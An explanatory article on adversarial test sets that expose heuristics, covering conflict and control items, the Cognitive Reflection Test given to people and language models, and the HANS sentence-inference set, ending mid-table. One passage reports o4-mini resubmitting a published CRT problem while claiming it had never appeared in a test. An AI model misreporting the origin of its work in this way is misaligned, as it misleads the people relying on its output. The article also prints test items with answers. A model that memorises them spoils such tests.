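# Adversarial test sets that penalise common heuristics

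## What a heuristic is and how a test can expose one

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives the right answer in most cases met so far and the wrong one in some others. An adversarial test set concentrates on the cases where a heuristic fails. Researchers pick a rule that people or computer models are likely to use and write questions on which it gives the wrong answer, so that only a solver that attends to the question itself does well. Psychologists were giving people problems of this kind in the early 1970s, and researchers now also write them for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In both cases they want to test generalisation, which means doing a task correctly on cases that differ from those learned from.

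### Why a rule that usually works survives

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, compared heuristics with the way people judge distance. Near objects usually look sharper than far ones, so people take sharpness as a sign of nearness. This rule usually works, but people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Judgments of probability go wrong in a similar way. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the rest were told the reverse. Their estimates should have differed a great deal, but they were almost the same, because people had judged by how closely each sketch resembled a typical engineer. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch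 to read, so they did not lack the knowledge.

Models acquire rules of thumb through training, which adjusts their internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on the training examples. A rule that is right on nine examples in ten removes most of the loss early in training. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) argue in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, which introduced the sentence-inference set HANS, that the loss then does little to make the model learn anything better.

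A model can keep relying on a rule that fails on a tenth of its training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in a simple case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 artificial examples. Each example had one feature that always matched the correct label, a second that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. The fallible feature's values were ten times larger than the perfect one's. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training examples. On fresh examples, it was right about 90% of the time where the fallible feature agreed with the label and about 30% where the two disagreed.

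This happens because this kind of training favours solutions with small weights. The fallible feature is large, so even a small weight on it changes the output a lot, which is enough to fit nine-tenths of the examples. The classifier fits the exceptions through the noise columns, in effect memorising accidental details that don't help with new exceptions. That leaves almost no training error to correct, and the perfect feature still counts for less than the fallible one.

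How prominent does a fallible cue have to be? In a toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), learning favours the cue when

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s is the strength of the cue, β_c the strength of the sound feature and α the share of examples on which the cue is right. For a cue that is right 90% of the time the bracket is 0.8, so the cue wins if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the sound feature. A cue that is right only 60% of the time must be more than five times as strong.

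The amount of data also affects whether a learner keeps a simple rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the data in as few bits as possible. On this view, a learner switches to a more complicated rule once that rule saves more bits on the data than it adds in its own description. Suppose the fuller rule takes 1,000 extra bits to write down and saves 5 bits on every exception to the simple one. The savings equal the extra bits after 200 exceptions, or 2,000 examples if one in ten is an exception. If the data contain no exceptions, the simple rule always gives the shorter description.

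People who learn a task like this from scratch behave much like small networks. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, had 207 people sort pictures of bugs into good and bad by trial and error. A rule based on a single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs and the wrong answer for the other two, the exceptions. Among the 63 people who saw rule-following bugs and exceptions mixed throughout, accuracy on the exceptions in the first block was 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. After 240 trials, 44% of these people answered in line with both the rule and its exceptions, and 30% still followed the rule alone. The figures for networks trained on the same sequences were 41% and 40%. But when the experimenters introduced the exceptions gradually, the share of people who mastered both the rule and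 its exceptions rose to 65%.

The score below 50% suggests that the solver is using a heuristic. A solver that knew nothing about the exceptions and guessed would get about half of them right, so doing reliably worse requires a rule that favours the wrong answer.

### Why an ordinary test misses the rule

Researchers usually test a model by splitting one collection of examples at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Both parts then contain the same regularities in the same proportions, so a rule that works on the first also works on the second. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count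 the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three do well on test pictures from the same source. The network had learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an older, cruder experiment that brightened every photograph of a dog and darkened every photograph of a cat. The network classified both the training photographs and the altered test photographs perfectly, but failed on unaltered ones.

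The classifier that Puli and colleagues trained would also score respectably on a test drawn from the same source as its training data. The fallible feature would be right on nine-tenths of the items, where the classifier is 90% accurate, and wrong on the other tenth, where the classifier is 30% accurate. Overall accuracy would be 84%, and an examiner who saw only that figure could not tell that the classifier does worse than chance when the feature is wrong.

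Choosing the model with the best score does not help when several models tie. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets their starting weights. The models had equivalent scores on ordinary tests but behaved quite differently on tests designed to probe specific weaknesses. To find out which rule a model has learned, an examiner has to test it on cases where the candidate rules give different answers.

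### Conflict items, control items and matched pairs

Shoppers often assume that the larger pack costs less per gram, and they are usually right. A test question might ask which costs less per gram, a 500 g bag of rice for £1.00 or a 1 kg bag for £2.20. Two small bags give a kilogram for £2.00, so the correct answer is the small bag. This question is a *conflict item*, a test item on which the targeted heuristic gives the wrong answer. "The large bag" is the *lure*, the wrong answer that the heuristic produces.

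If the price is £1.80 instead of £2.20 and everything else stays the same, the large bag is the better buy and the heuristic gives the right answer. This second version is a *control item*. The two versions form a *matched pair* because they differ only in the price, which changes the correct answer. Both need the same calculation, and both prices are 20p from the break-even point, so neither version should be much harder than the other for someone who works it out.

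Psychologists have long used pairs of this sort. *Analytic and heuristic processes in the detection and resolution of conflict* (Ferreira, Mata and colleagues) describes a task in which people choose between two chances of winning, such as 1 in 10 and 9 in 100. The second has more winning tickets, which attracts people, but the first is the better bet. If the 9 is changed to 11, the attractive option is also the correct one. In machine learning, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small manual edits to items from ten language datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Most of the edits changed the correct answer, and model performance was up to 25% lower on the edited items. Small edits are useful because they leave in place whatever accidental cues the original wording carried, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat its old answer.

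The control items detect *over-correction*, which is rejecting the heuristic's answer when it is right. A solver that has seen many trick questions about shopping may answer "the small bag" whatever the prices are, and so get the £2.20 version right and the £1.80 version wrong.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies with their answers, in a model's training data. If the training data include a website with the rice question and its answer, a model can answer correctly without comparing any prices. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that a lookup table could reproduce a dataset's labels just as well. A model that has memorised only the £2.20 version may also answer "the small bag" to the £1.80 version, giving the same answers on that pair as an over-correcting model.

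### What the gap between the two scores measures

When a test has both conflict and control items, a simple calculation estimates how often a heuristic decides the answer. Suppose a model follows the heuristic on a share h of items and works through the rest with accuracy a. The heuristic is always wrong on conflict items, so the model can earn marks there only when it doesn't follow the heuristic. On control items, the heuristic is always right.

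Conflict score = (1 − h)a

Control score = h + (1 − h)a

The control score minus the conflict score equals h, the share of items on which the model relied on the heuristic. If h = 0.3 and a, the model's accuracy on the remaining items, is 0.9, the conflict score is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, and the control score is 30% plus 63%, or 93%, a gap of 30 points. An examiner who knows only the two scores can also recover a by dividing 0.63 by 0.7. With 100 independent items of each kind, sampling error alone makes the gap uncertain by roughly 11 points in either direction, so small differences between models are weak evidence on sets of this size.

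The calculation assumes that the two groups of items are equally difficult for a solver that works on the problem. Suppose instead that the conflict questions about rice use awkward weights, such as 350 g and 825 g, and that accuracy without the heuristic is 70% on them and 90% on the controls. The gap then becomes

h + (1 − h)(a_control − a_conflict)

With h still at 0.3, the scores are 49% and 93%, so the estimate of h is 0.44. A model that never uses the heuristic would score 70% and 90%, and an examiner would wrongly estimate its reliance on the heuristic at 20%. Matched pairs are the main protection against this error.

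A second assumption is that the heuristic determines the answer whenever the model uses it. If the model uses the heuristic on 30% of items but overrides it on a third of those, the gap drops to 20 points. The gap therefore measures how often the heuristic determines the answer, not how often it has some influence.

The model must also use the heuristic equally often on both kinds of item. This is doubtful for people. Earlier studies of the winning-tickets task found slower responses on conflict items, which suggests that people often notice the clash, and some may then abandon the heuristic. If a solver used the heuristic on 30% of control items but only 10% of conflict items, with a at 0.9, it would score 93% on control items and 81% on conflict items, a gap of only 12 points.

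Psychologists have argued over this type of calculation for decades. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, traces it to a procedure Larry Jacoby published in 1991, which estimates how much each of two mental processes contributes by comparing a condition where they agree with one where they conflict. Critics doubted that the two processes are independent. The procedure also assumes that each process works the same way in both conditions, which Balota considers a strong assumption.

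What the scores mean also depends on which process acts first. Ferreira, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2006), in *Automatic and Controlled Components of Judgment and Decision Making*, applied Jacoby's equations to the engineers and lawyers problem, and made control versions by inverting the proportions. In their equations the sound method has priority, and the heuristic decides only when the sound method fails to. With two possible answers per item, the model that scored 63% on conflict items and 93% on control items gave the heuristic's answer on 37% of the conflict items and 93% of the control items. On these equations, the difference of 56 points is the share of items that the sound method decides. The same difference is the selectivity score that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use for language models in *The Model Says Walk*, which is how much more often a model takes the non-heuristic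 answer when that answer is correct than when it is wrong. This reading and the earlier one both fit the two scores perfectly, so the scores cannot show which of them describes the solver.

### Four profiles

Four extreme solvers show why an examiner needs both kinds of item. Each answers 100 matched pairs of items, with two possible answers per item. The follower always gives the heuristic's answer, the guesser tosses a coin, the sound solver solves every problem correctly, and the rejecter always gives the answer opposite to the heuristic's. The guesser's figures are averages.

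| Solver | Conflict items right | Control items right | Total of 200 | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Guesser | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| Sound solver | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Rejecter | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

On conflict items alone, the sound solver and the rejecter both score perfectly, even though the rejecter never compares prices. Adding more conflict items would not separate them. On control items alone, the follower ties with the sound solver. Pooling all 200 items gives the follower, the guesser and the rejecter the same total. Reporting the gap without the scores behind it does not separate the guesser from the sound solver, because the gap is zero for both.

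Real models mix these habits, and the mixture can hide them. Suppose a model follows the heuristic on 20% of items, rejects it automatically on another 20%, and answers the rest with 90% accuracy. It scores 74% on both conflict and control items, so the gap is zero even though the model ignores the facts of the problem on 40% of items. Li and colleagues found this kind of over-correction when they put matched practical questions to ten language models. On the versions where the heuristic was right, the models rejected its answer in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with about 10% for human raters.

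## The Cognitive Reflection Test, in people and in language models

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a set of three short maths problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. Frederick introduced it in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) to measure whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball, and people have to find the price of the ball.

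Most people think of 10 cents, which is the lure. They take $1.00 away from $1.10, which would be right if the bat cost exactly $1.00. But a bat that costs $1.00 more than a 10-cent ball costs $1.10, and the two together then cost $1.20. If x is the price of the ball in dollars,

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents.

In the second problem, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The lure is 100 minutes. Each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is still 5 minutes. In the third problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. Asked when it covered half the lake, many people halve 48 and say day 24. The patch doubles on the last day, so it covered half the lake on day 47.

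Frederick collected answers from 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities. They solved 1.24 of the three problems on average. A third solved none, and 17% solved all three. The mean was 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 0.57 at the University of Toledo.

Even people who find the right answer seem to think of the lure first. Frederick found scripts on which someone had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents, but none with the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, guessing that 92% of others would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%.

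The scores attracted interest because they correlated with people's other decisions. When offered a hypothetical choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, 60% of people with perfect scores chose to wait, compared with 35% of those who scored zero.

Many researchers have since written new problems of this type. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) set three conditions for a valid one. First, it needs an answer that looks obvious and is wrong. Frederick's counterexample is the square root of 19,163. No number comes to mind immediately, so a mistake reveals nothing about a first impulse. Second, it needs a single correct answer that people can reach by reflection, because otherwise the obvious answer might be defensible. Third, it must differ substantially from published problems, or people may remember the solution.

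### Reflection, numeracy or memory

Someone who realises that 10 cents is wrong still has to work out the right price. Frederick thought this step hardly mattered, because nearly everyone who avoided the lure answered correctly. But in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters (2015) found that more than a third of those who avoided the lure on the bat-and-ball problem still got it wrong. In their more varied sample of about 1,400 American adults, 78% gave the lure, 14% gave the right answer and 8% made some other mistake.

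Sinayev and Peters used this to split the test into a lure-avoidance score, which is how often a person avoided the lure, and a calculation score, which is how often the person was right after avoiding it. They checked which score predicted sensible judgments elsewhere, such as not rating a trip to the dentist for a filling as more likely than a trip for any reason. The calculation score predicted these judgments, and adding the lure-avoidance score did not improve the prediction. A second study gave a similar result for choices with real money and for financial outcomes such as repaying loans on time. Sinayev and Peters concluded that the CRT predicts good decisions because it measures numeracy, the ability to work with numbers.

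The two abilities are hard to separate, however. Checking whether 10 cents is right takes arithmetic, and the more numerate people in the study also avoided the lure more often. But weak arithmetic doesn't explain the pattern of mistakes very well. We would expect people who were merely bad at arithmetic to give all sorts of wrong prices, yet about nine in ten of the wrong answers were 10 cents.

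In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013), De Neys, Rossi and Houdé paired the bat-and-ball problem with a control problem about a magazine and a banana that cost $2.90 together. The magazine costs $2, so the quick subtraction gives the right answer, 90 cents. According to PsyPost's *We know when we're being lazy thinkers*, 98% of people solved this version and 21% solved the standard one. People who gave the intuitive wrong answer to the standard version were less confident in it than in their answer to the control, which suggests that many of them sensed that something was wrong.

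This shows that people can subtract and that they understand questions of this kind. It doesn't settle the argument about numeracy, because the control requires one subtraction and the standard version requires an equation. The 77-point gap therefore probably overstates how many people took the lure. In Sinayev and Peters's sample, 64% of those who avoided the lure found the right answer. At that rate, a score of 21% would mean about 67% of people took the lure.

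A 2023 experiment in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* used harder comparison problems. In one, people had to find the price of a piece of fruit, given that a cake and the fruit cost $8.47 together and the cake cost $6.71. The problem has no intuitive answer and the subtraction is awkward, but people solved an average of 2.44 out of three such problems, compared with only 1.36 out of three problems with a lure. Again, though, the fruit problem needs no equation, so the lure may not explain the whole difference.

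The cleanest test would keep the equation and remove the lure. Frederick tried this with a problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The bagel costs 12 cents, found the same way as the price of the ball in the bat and ball problem. Frederick reported that people did much better on this problem than on the bat and ball, but gave no figures. Sinayev and Peters point to a later experiment in which 58% of people got similar problems wrong.

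Another approach is to take out most of the arithmetic, as Thomson and Oppenheimer did in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (2016), which introduced a four-item test known as CRT-2. One question asks how much dirt is in a hole measuring 3 feet in each direction. Many people multiply and say 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave CRT-2 to 471 adults in Britain and the United States. Of the answers that avoided the lure, 93% were correct, compared with 64% for the bat and ball by Sinayev and Peters's figures. The samples differ, but on CRT-2 catching the mistake seems to be nearly the same as solving the problem, as Frederick originally supposed.

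The remaining factor is memory. The bat-and-ball problem has appeared in popular books and many online surveys, and CRT-2 is now widely known. Depending on the CRT-2 item, 41% to 75% of people in the 2026 study had seen it before. The lure made up 16% of answers from people who had seen the item and 34% from those who had not. Part of this difference may come from other ways in which people who take many surveys differ from those who don't. After adjusting for familiarity, Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that 33% of answers would have been lures if nobody had seen the items, compared with 23% in the raw data.

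They also assembled four new problems, most of which few people had seen before. On these, 41% of answers were lures, 23% were other mistakes and 36% were correct. Scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so either test alone is a rough guide to how reflective a person is.

### From GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4

The original problems and their answers are probably in language models' training data. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) therefore used 150 new problems, 50 modelled on each of Frederick's three. They gave these problems to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and a random selection to each of 455 people.

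The smallest models mostly failed to understand the questions. GPT-1 answered "a lot" to a question about a colony of bats that doubles in size. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models got 15% of the problems right, nearly all of them versions of the widget problem. Those can be solved by a shortcut, because the right answer is usually the number that appears most often in the question. These models tended to repeat that number on other problems too.

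As language models improved, they began to give the intuitive but wrong answers, and the largest GPT-3 models did so more often than people. The later ChatGPT models gave these answers less often than the largest GPT-3 models.

| Solver | Correct | Lure | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

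The rise in lure answers fits the view that heuristics are rules that usually work. A model has to interpret a question fairly well before it can make the same mistake people do.

Hagendorff and colleagues looked for the cause of the later drop. The ChatGPT models nearly always wrote out their working, and the older models did not. When the researchers told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, the share of its answers that matched the lure fell from 80% to 29%, but the share that were correct rose only from 5% to 28%. The other 43% avoided the lure but were still wrong, as people's answers sometimes are.

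Writing out their reasoning only partly explained the models' scores. ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when told to give the shortest possible answer with no reasoning, and it gave the intuitive wrong answer 10% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well without reasoning as with it. Hagendorff and colleagues suggested that these models had seen enough similar problems in training to answer them directly, but OpenAI had published too little about the training for anyone to check.

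GPT-3-davinci-003 picked up the pattern when it was tested again with solved examples of the same type before each question. Two examples raised its accuracy on the widget problems from 2% to 92%. Seven examples raised it from 12% to 92% on the doubling problems, and 30 raised it from zero to 78% on the bat-and-ball type.

But each type has a simple formula, which for the doubling problems is the total time minus one. A model that has learned this formula can answer all 50 of them without reasoning about growth, which replaces one heuristic with another. Since all 150 problems were conflict items, high scores on them could not show whether a model had done this.

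### Adding the control versions

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) filled this gap by testing each of the same 150 problems alongside a control version. The bat-and-ball controls give the price of one item, the widget controls keep the number of workers the same, and the lily-pad controls remove the doubling. A model that always subtracts one from the total time would fail the lily-pad controls.

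The model tested, Jev, chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each, without writing any reasoning. It got 99% of the conflict items and 96% of the controls right. Its selectivity is therefore at least 95 points, which rules out wholesale over-correction and rote repetition of the answers to the 150 published problems.

The format made the task easier, though, because each question came with four possible answers. A solver can check 5 cents against the prices in the question without deriving it. Frederick's test and the 2023 experiment asked for open answers, so Jev's 99% is not directly comparable with the 38% for people or the 96% for ChatGPT-4. Yang and colleagues tested no other model on these items.

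Their first attempt also shows how easily a faulty control can look like over-correction. Jev initially scored 88% on the controls. One of them asked how long 7 people take to make 4 jackets if 7 people make 7 jackets in 7 hours. The researchers expected the answer 4 hours, but if each person makes a whole jacket, 7 hours is equally valid. In other controls, they had replaced the doubling clause with a sentence about constant growth, which made no sense for, say, a falling branch. After Yang and colleagues clarified the wording, the score on the controls rose to 96%. Accuracy on the conflict items was 99% both times.

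### Lures from models that are playing a part

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments, but a model that never makes human mistakes is a poor substitute. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead and colleagues tested whether models could make these mistakes on request. They wrote 150 profiles of imaginary people, each with an age, a personality and a level of reflectiveness from 0 to 4. Each model answered the four CRT-2 problems and the four newer ones in the role of each person, which gave 1,200 answers per setting.

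| Model | Setting | Lures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Default | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Minimal thinking | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Thinking on | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Thinking off | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | High reasoning effort | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Reasoning off | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Default | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Thinking on | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Thinking off | 1.2% |
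| GPT-5.6 Sol | High reasoning effort | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No reasoning | 0.0% |

A model instructed to imitate an unreflective person may give the lure because it fits the role, just as an actor playing a careless shopper can say "10 cents" while knowing that the ball costs 5. Such answers are not evidence that the model itself relies on the heuristic, so this table does not rank the models by how gullible they are. To test whether a model relies on the heuristic, an examiner would have to give it the same problems without a role.

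Several of the results look more like imitation than genuine error. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave many more lure answers with thinking turned on. If those answers came from a failure to check, extra thinking should have reduced them, as the instruction to use algebra did for GPT-3-davinci-003. The two models plausibly used the extra thinking to work out what the character would say.

In larger runs with 471 profiles each, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro also gave far fewer lures when the profile described a more reflective person. In Claude Sonnet 5's run, a third of the CRT-2 answers were lures, the same as the familiarity-adjusted rate for people. But half of its characters got every CRT-2 problem right, and most of the others got one or none right. The characters' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.36 for people. Weatherhead and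 colleagues suggest that models use the profile's level of reflectiveness as a general way of answering, so a character who fails one problem tends to fail them all.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, got every problem right in every role. Weatherhead and colleagues then changed only the role instructions, telling it that plausible wrong answers counted as correct role performance. With 100 profiles of unreflective people, lures rose from zero to 10.2% of its answers.

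A lure rate near zero is more informative about the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the lure answer once in 2,400 responses, even though many of the characters it played were supposed to be unreflective, so it is unlikely to depend on these heuristics. But CRT-2 and its answers are public, so contamination could explain some of this result. The rate was just as low on the newer problems, although those may also circulate online. Lure rates on conflict items do not show whether the model over-corrects on control items.

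### Asking models to write the problems

Writing a valid CRT problem tests a model differently from solving one, because the model has to invent a lure without falling for it. In the 2025 study, Weatherhead and colleagues asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for four new problems per session. In half the sessions the models had to invent the problems, and in the other half they had to find existing trick questions that were not already in a CRT. Of 256 problems, 59 were valid at the first attempt. The success rate was 17% for invented problems and 29% for found ones. A common fault was submitting a thinly disguised version of a published CRT problem.

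The researchers told the models which problems had failed, asked them to explain why, and gave them their own advice when they tried again. The share of valid problems rose from 23% to 44%. Much of that gain may come from the second attempt itself, since retrying without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice. When the second attempt also failed, it had the same type of fault as the first 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected by chance.

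These figures depend on strict and imperfect marking. Three language models graded each problem, and an objection from any one of them was enough to fail it. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with human graders' verdicts. The results also cannot show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

One of the failures came from o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, which proposed the lily-pad problem. It wrote in its reasoning that it must not copy from existing tests, but that the lily-pad problem was a popular riddle that had never been in one. When it tried again, it submitted the same problem with the same justification.

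## HANS, a test of word-overlap shortcuts in sentence inference

McCoy and colleagues published HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) in 2019. It targets rules that a model could learn from its training data, so the researchers could count how often the data supported each one. The Cognitive Reflection Test, by contrast, targets rules of thumb that people already have when they take it.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". "I have a house in Carrollton" does not follow from "I live in Carrollton", because the speaker might rent a flat. Both examples are slightly shortened from MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 pairs from several genres of writing. Each pair is labelled as entailment (the hypothesis follows),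 contradiction or neutral.

### Three nested heuristics

A model can get many such pairs right by comparing their words and ignoring their meaning. The lexical overlap heuristic is to answer "follows" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", because the second sentence reverses who paid whom.

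The subsequence heuristic accepts a hypothesis only if its words appear side by side in the premise, in the same order. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which contains "the actor danced" although the doctor did the dancing. The constituent heuristic accepts only complete grammatical units, such as clauses. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which leaves open whether the artist slept. Each heuristic is a special case of the one before, because a complete clause is a run of neighbouring words and any such run consists of words from the premise.

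McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that each heuristic gets right and wrong. The heuristics are nested, so the counts in the first row include those in the other two.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

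Even the 261 exceptions provide little training signal against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify those correctly by adding a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one training pair in 3,000.

These counts are a reason to expect a model to use the heuristics, but only testing can show whether it does. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case from the same field where predicting shortcut use from the data failed. In popular NLI datasets, one sentence of the pair is often enough to guess the label, but Srikanth and Rudinger showed in 2022 that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on this cue.

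### Thirty templates

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template by filling in different words, so HANS has 30,000 items, half of them control items and half conflict items. In one conflict template for the subsequence heuristic, the premise has the form "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" and the hypothesis repeats the second noun and the verb, as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

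Templates let the researchers control for several factors that could have confounded the results. A model could reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read, so the core vocabulary consists of nouns that make sense as the subject or object of any of the verbs. To recognise that "The doctor believed the lawyer" does not follow from "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", a model must have learned that a clause can follow "believed", so McCoy and colleagues only used verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction they needed. They also kept the three heuristics separate, so that a model could not get a lexical overlap item right or wrong by using one of the narrower heuristics.

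HANS has only two labels, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in many of its items. For example, if the actor was helped by the judge, the actor may or may not have helped the judge in return. The researchers counted both contradiction and neutral as "does not follow". *Generalization in NLI* (2021) points out that a model guessing at random among three labels would therefore favour "does not follow". It would get about 67% of the conflict items right and 33% of the controls.

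The method also has drawbacks. A thousand pairs from one template differ only in vocabulary, so they are far from a thousand independent tests. Most conflict and control items come from different sentence types and are not matched pairs. Since every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, a model that answered "follows" to all short, simple sentences would score the same as one that relied on overlap.

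### What the models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN receives a grammatical tree of each sentence. Google had already trained the fourth model, BERT, on a very large amount of ordinary text, and the researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on MNLI.

| Model | MNLI test | Control items | Conflict: overlap | Conflict: subsequence | Conflict: constituent |
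|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models were nearly perfect on the controls, where the heuristics give the right answer, but nine of their twelve scores on the conflict items were below 10%. BERT averaged 97% on the controls and 12% on the conflict items. By the simple calculation from the first section, this 85-point gap means that about 85% of BERT's answers came from the heuristics.

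BERT's accuracy varied widely between sentence types. It correctly answered 39% of the conflict items with "and", such as the premise "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists". It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The 39% overstates how well BERT did. On control items with the same kind of premise but a hypothesis that did follow, such as "The doctors saw the tourists", BERT wrongly answered "does not follow" 23% of the time. It therefore gave that answer only 16 percentage points more often when it was correct, and much of its success came from a general tendency to reject sentences with "and".

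BERT did better with clauses that begin with a word such as "if", "unless" or "because". It accepted nearly every hypothesis that repeated a "because" clause and rejected about half of those that repeated an "if" or "unless" clause. That difference of about 50 points requires some sensitivity to what the first word means. But BERT failed completely when the hypothesis repeated the other half of the sentence. From "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it always concluded that the lawyer danced.

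### What people did

Some HANS sentences are awkward to read, so the models might have failed because the test is hard. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of the items to three linguists who had not heard of the project and to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The linguists got 97% right and the Mechanical Turk participants got 76%, compared with the 92% that an earlier study had found for people on the same site with MNLI.

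However, people found the two kinds of item about equally hard, answering correctly on 75% of those where the hypothesis follows and 77% of those where it does not. If they had relied on word overlap, they would have done much better on the first kind, as the models did. The result also supports comparing the models' scores on the two kinds, since items of the second kind don't seem to be harder in themselves.

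The researchers excluded 105 of the 200 participants for missing at least one of ten very easy check questions, so these figures describe the more careful half. An even average can also hide mistakes on particular types of sentence. In an older experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin. The subsequence heuristic predicts this mistake for one of the HANS templates.

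### Retraining on similar sentences

To test whether the same models could learn to avoid the heuristics, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, enlarging it by about 8%. The new pairs came from the same thirty templates, but none of the pairs appeared in HANS. After retraining, BERT and ESIM got practically everything right, and SPINN scored at least 90% in every group. Only DA still did poorly, scoring 26% on the conflict items for lexical overlap, because many of these require knowing the word order. With the extra pairs, BERT and ESIM scored very slightly higher on the ordinary MNLI test, but SPINN scored about 3 points lower and DA about 6.

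A model could achieve this by memorising which templates go with which answer. To check, the researchers retrained each model five more times, each time leaving out six of the thirty sentence types and then testing the model on those six. Some of BERT's results are below, with the score before retraining on the left of each arrow.

| Withheld sentence type | Conflict items | Control items |
|---|---|---|
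| Phrase after a noun ("The judge behind the manager saw ...") | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Opening adverb ("Probably ..." or "Certainly ...") | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
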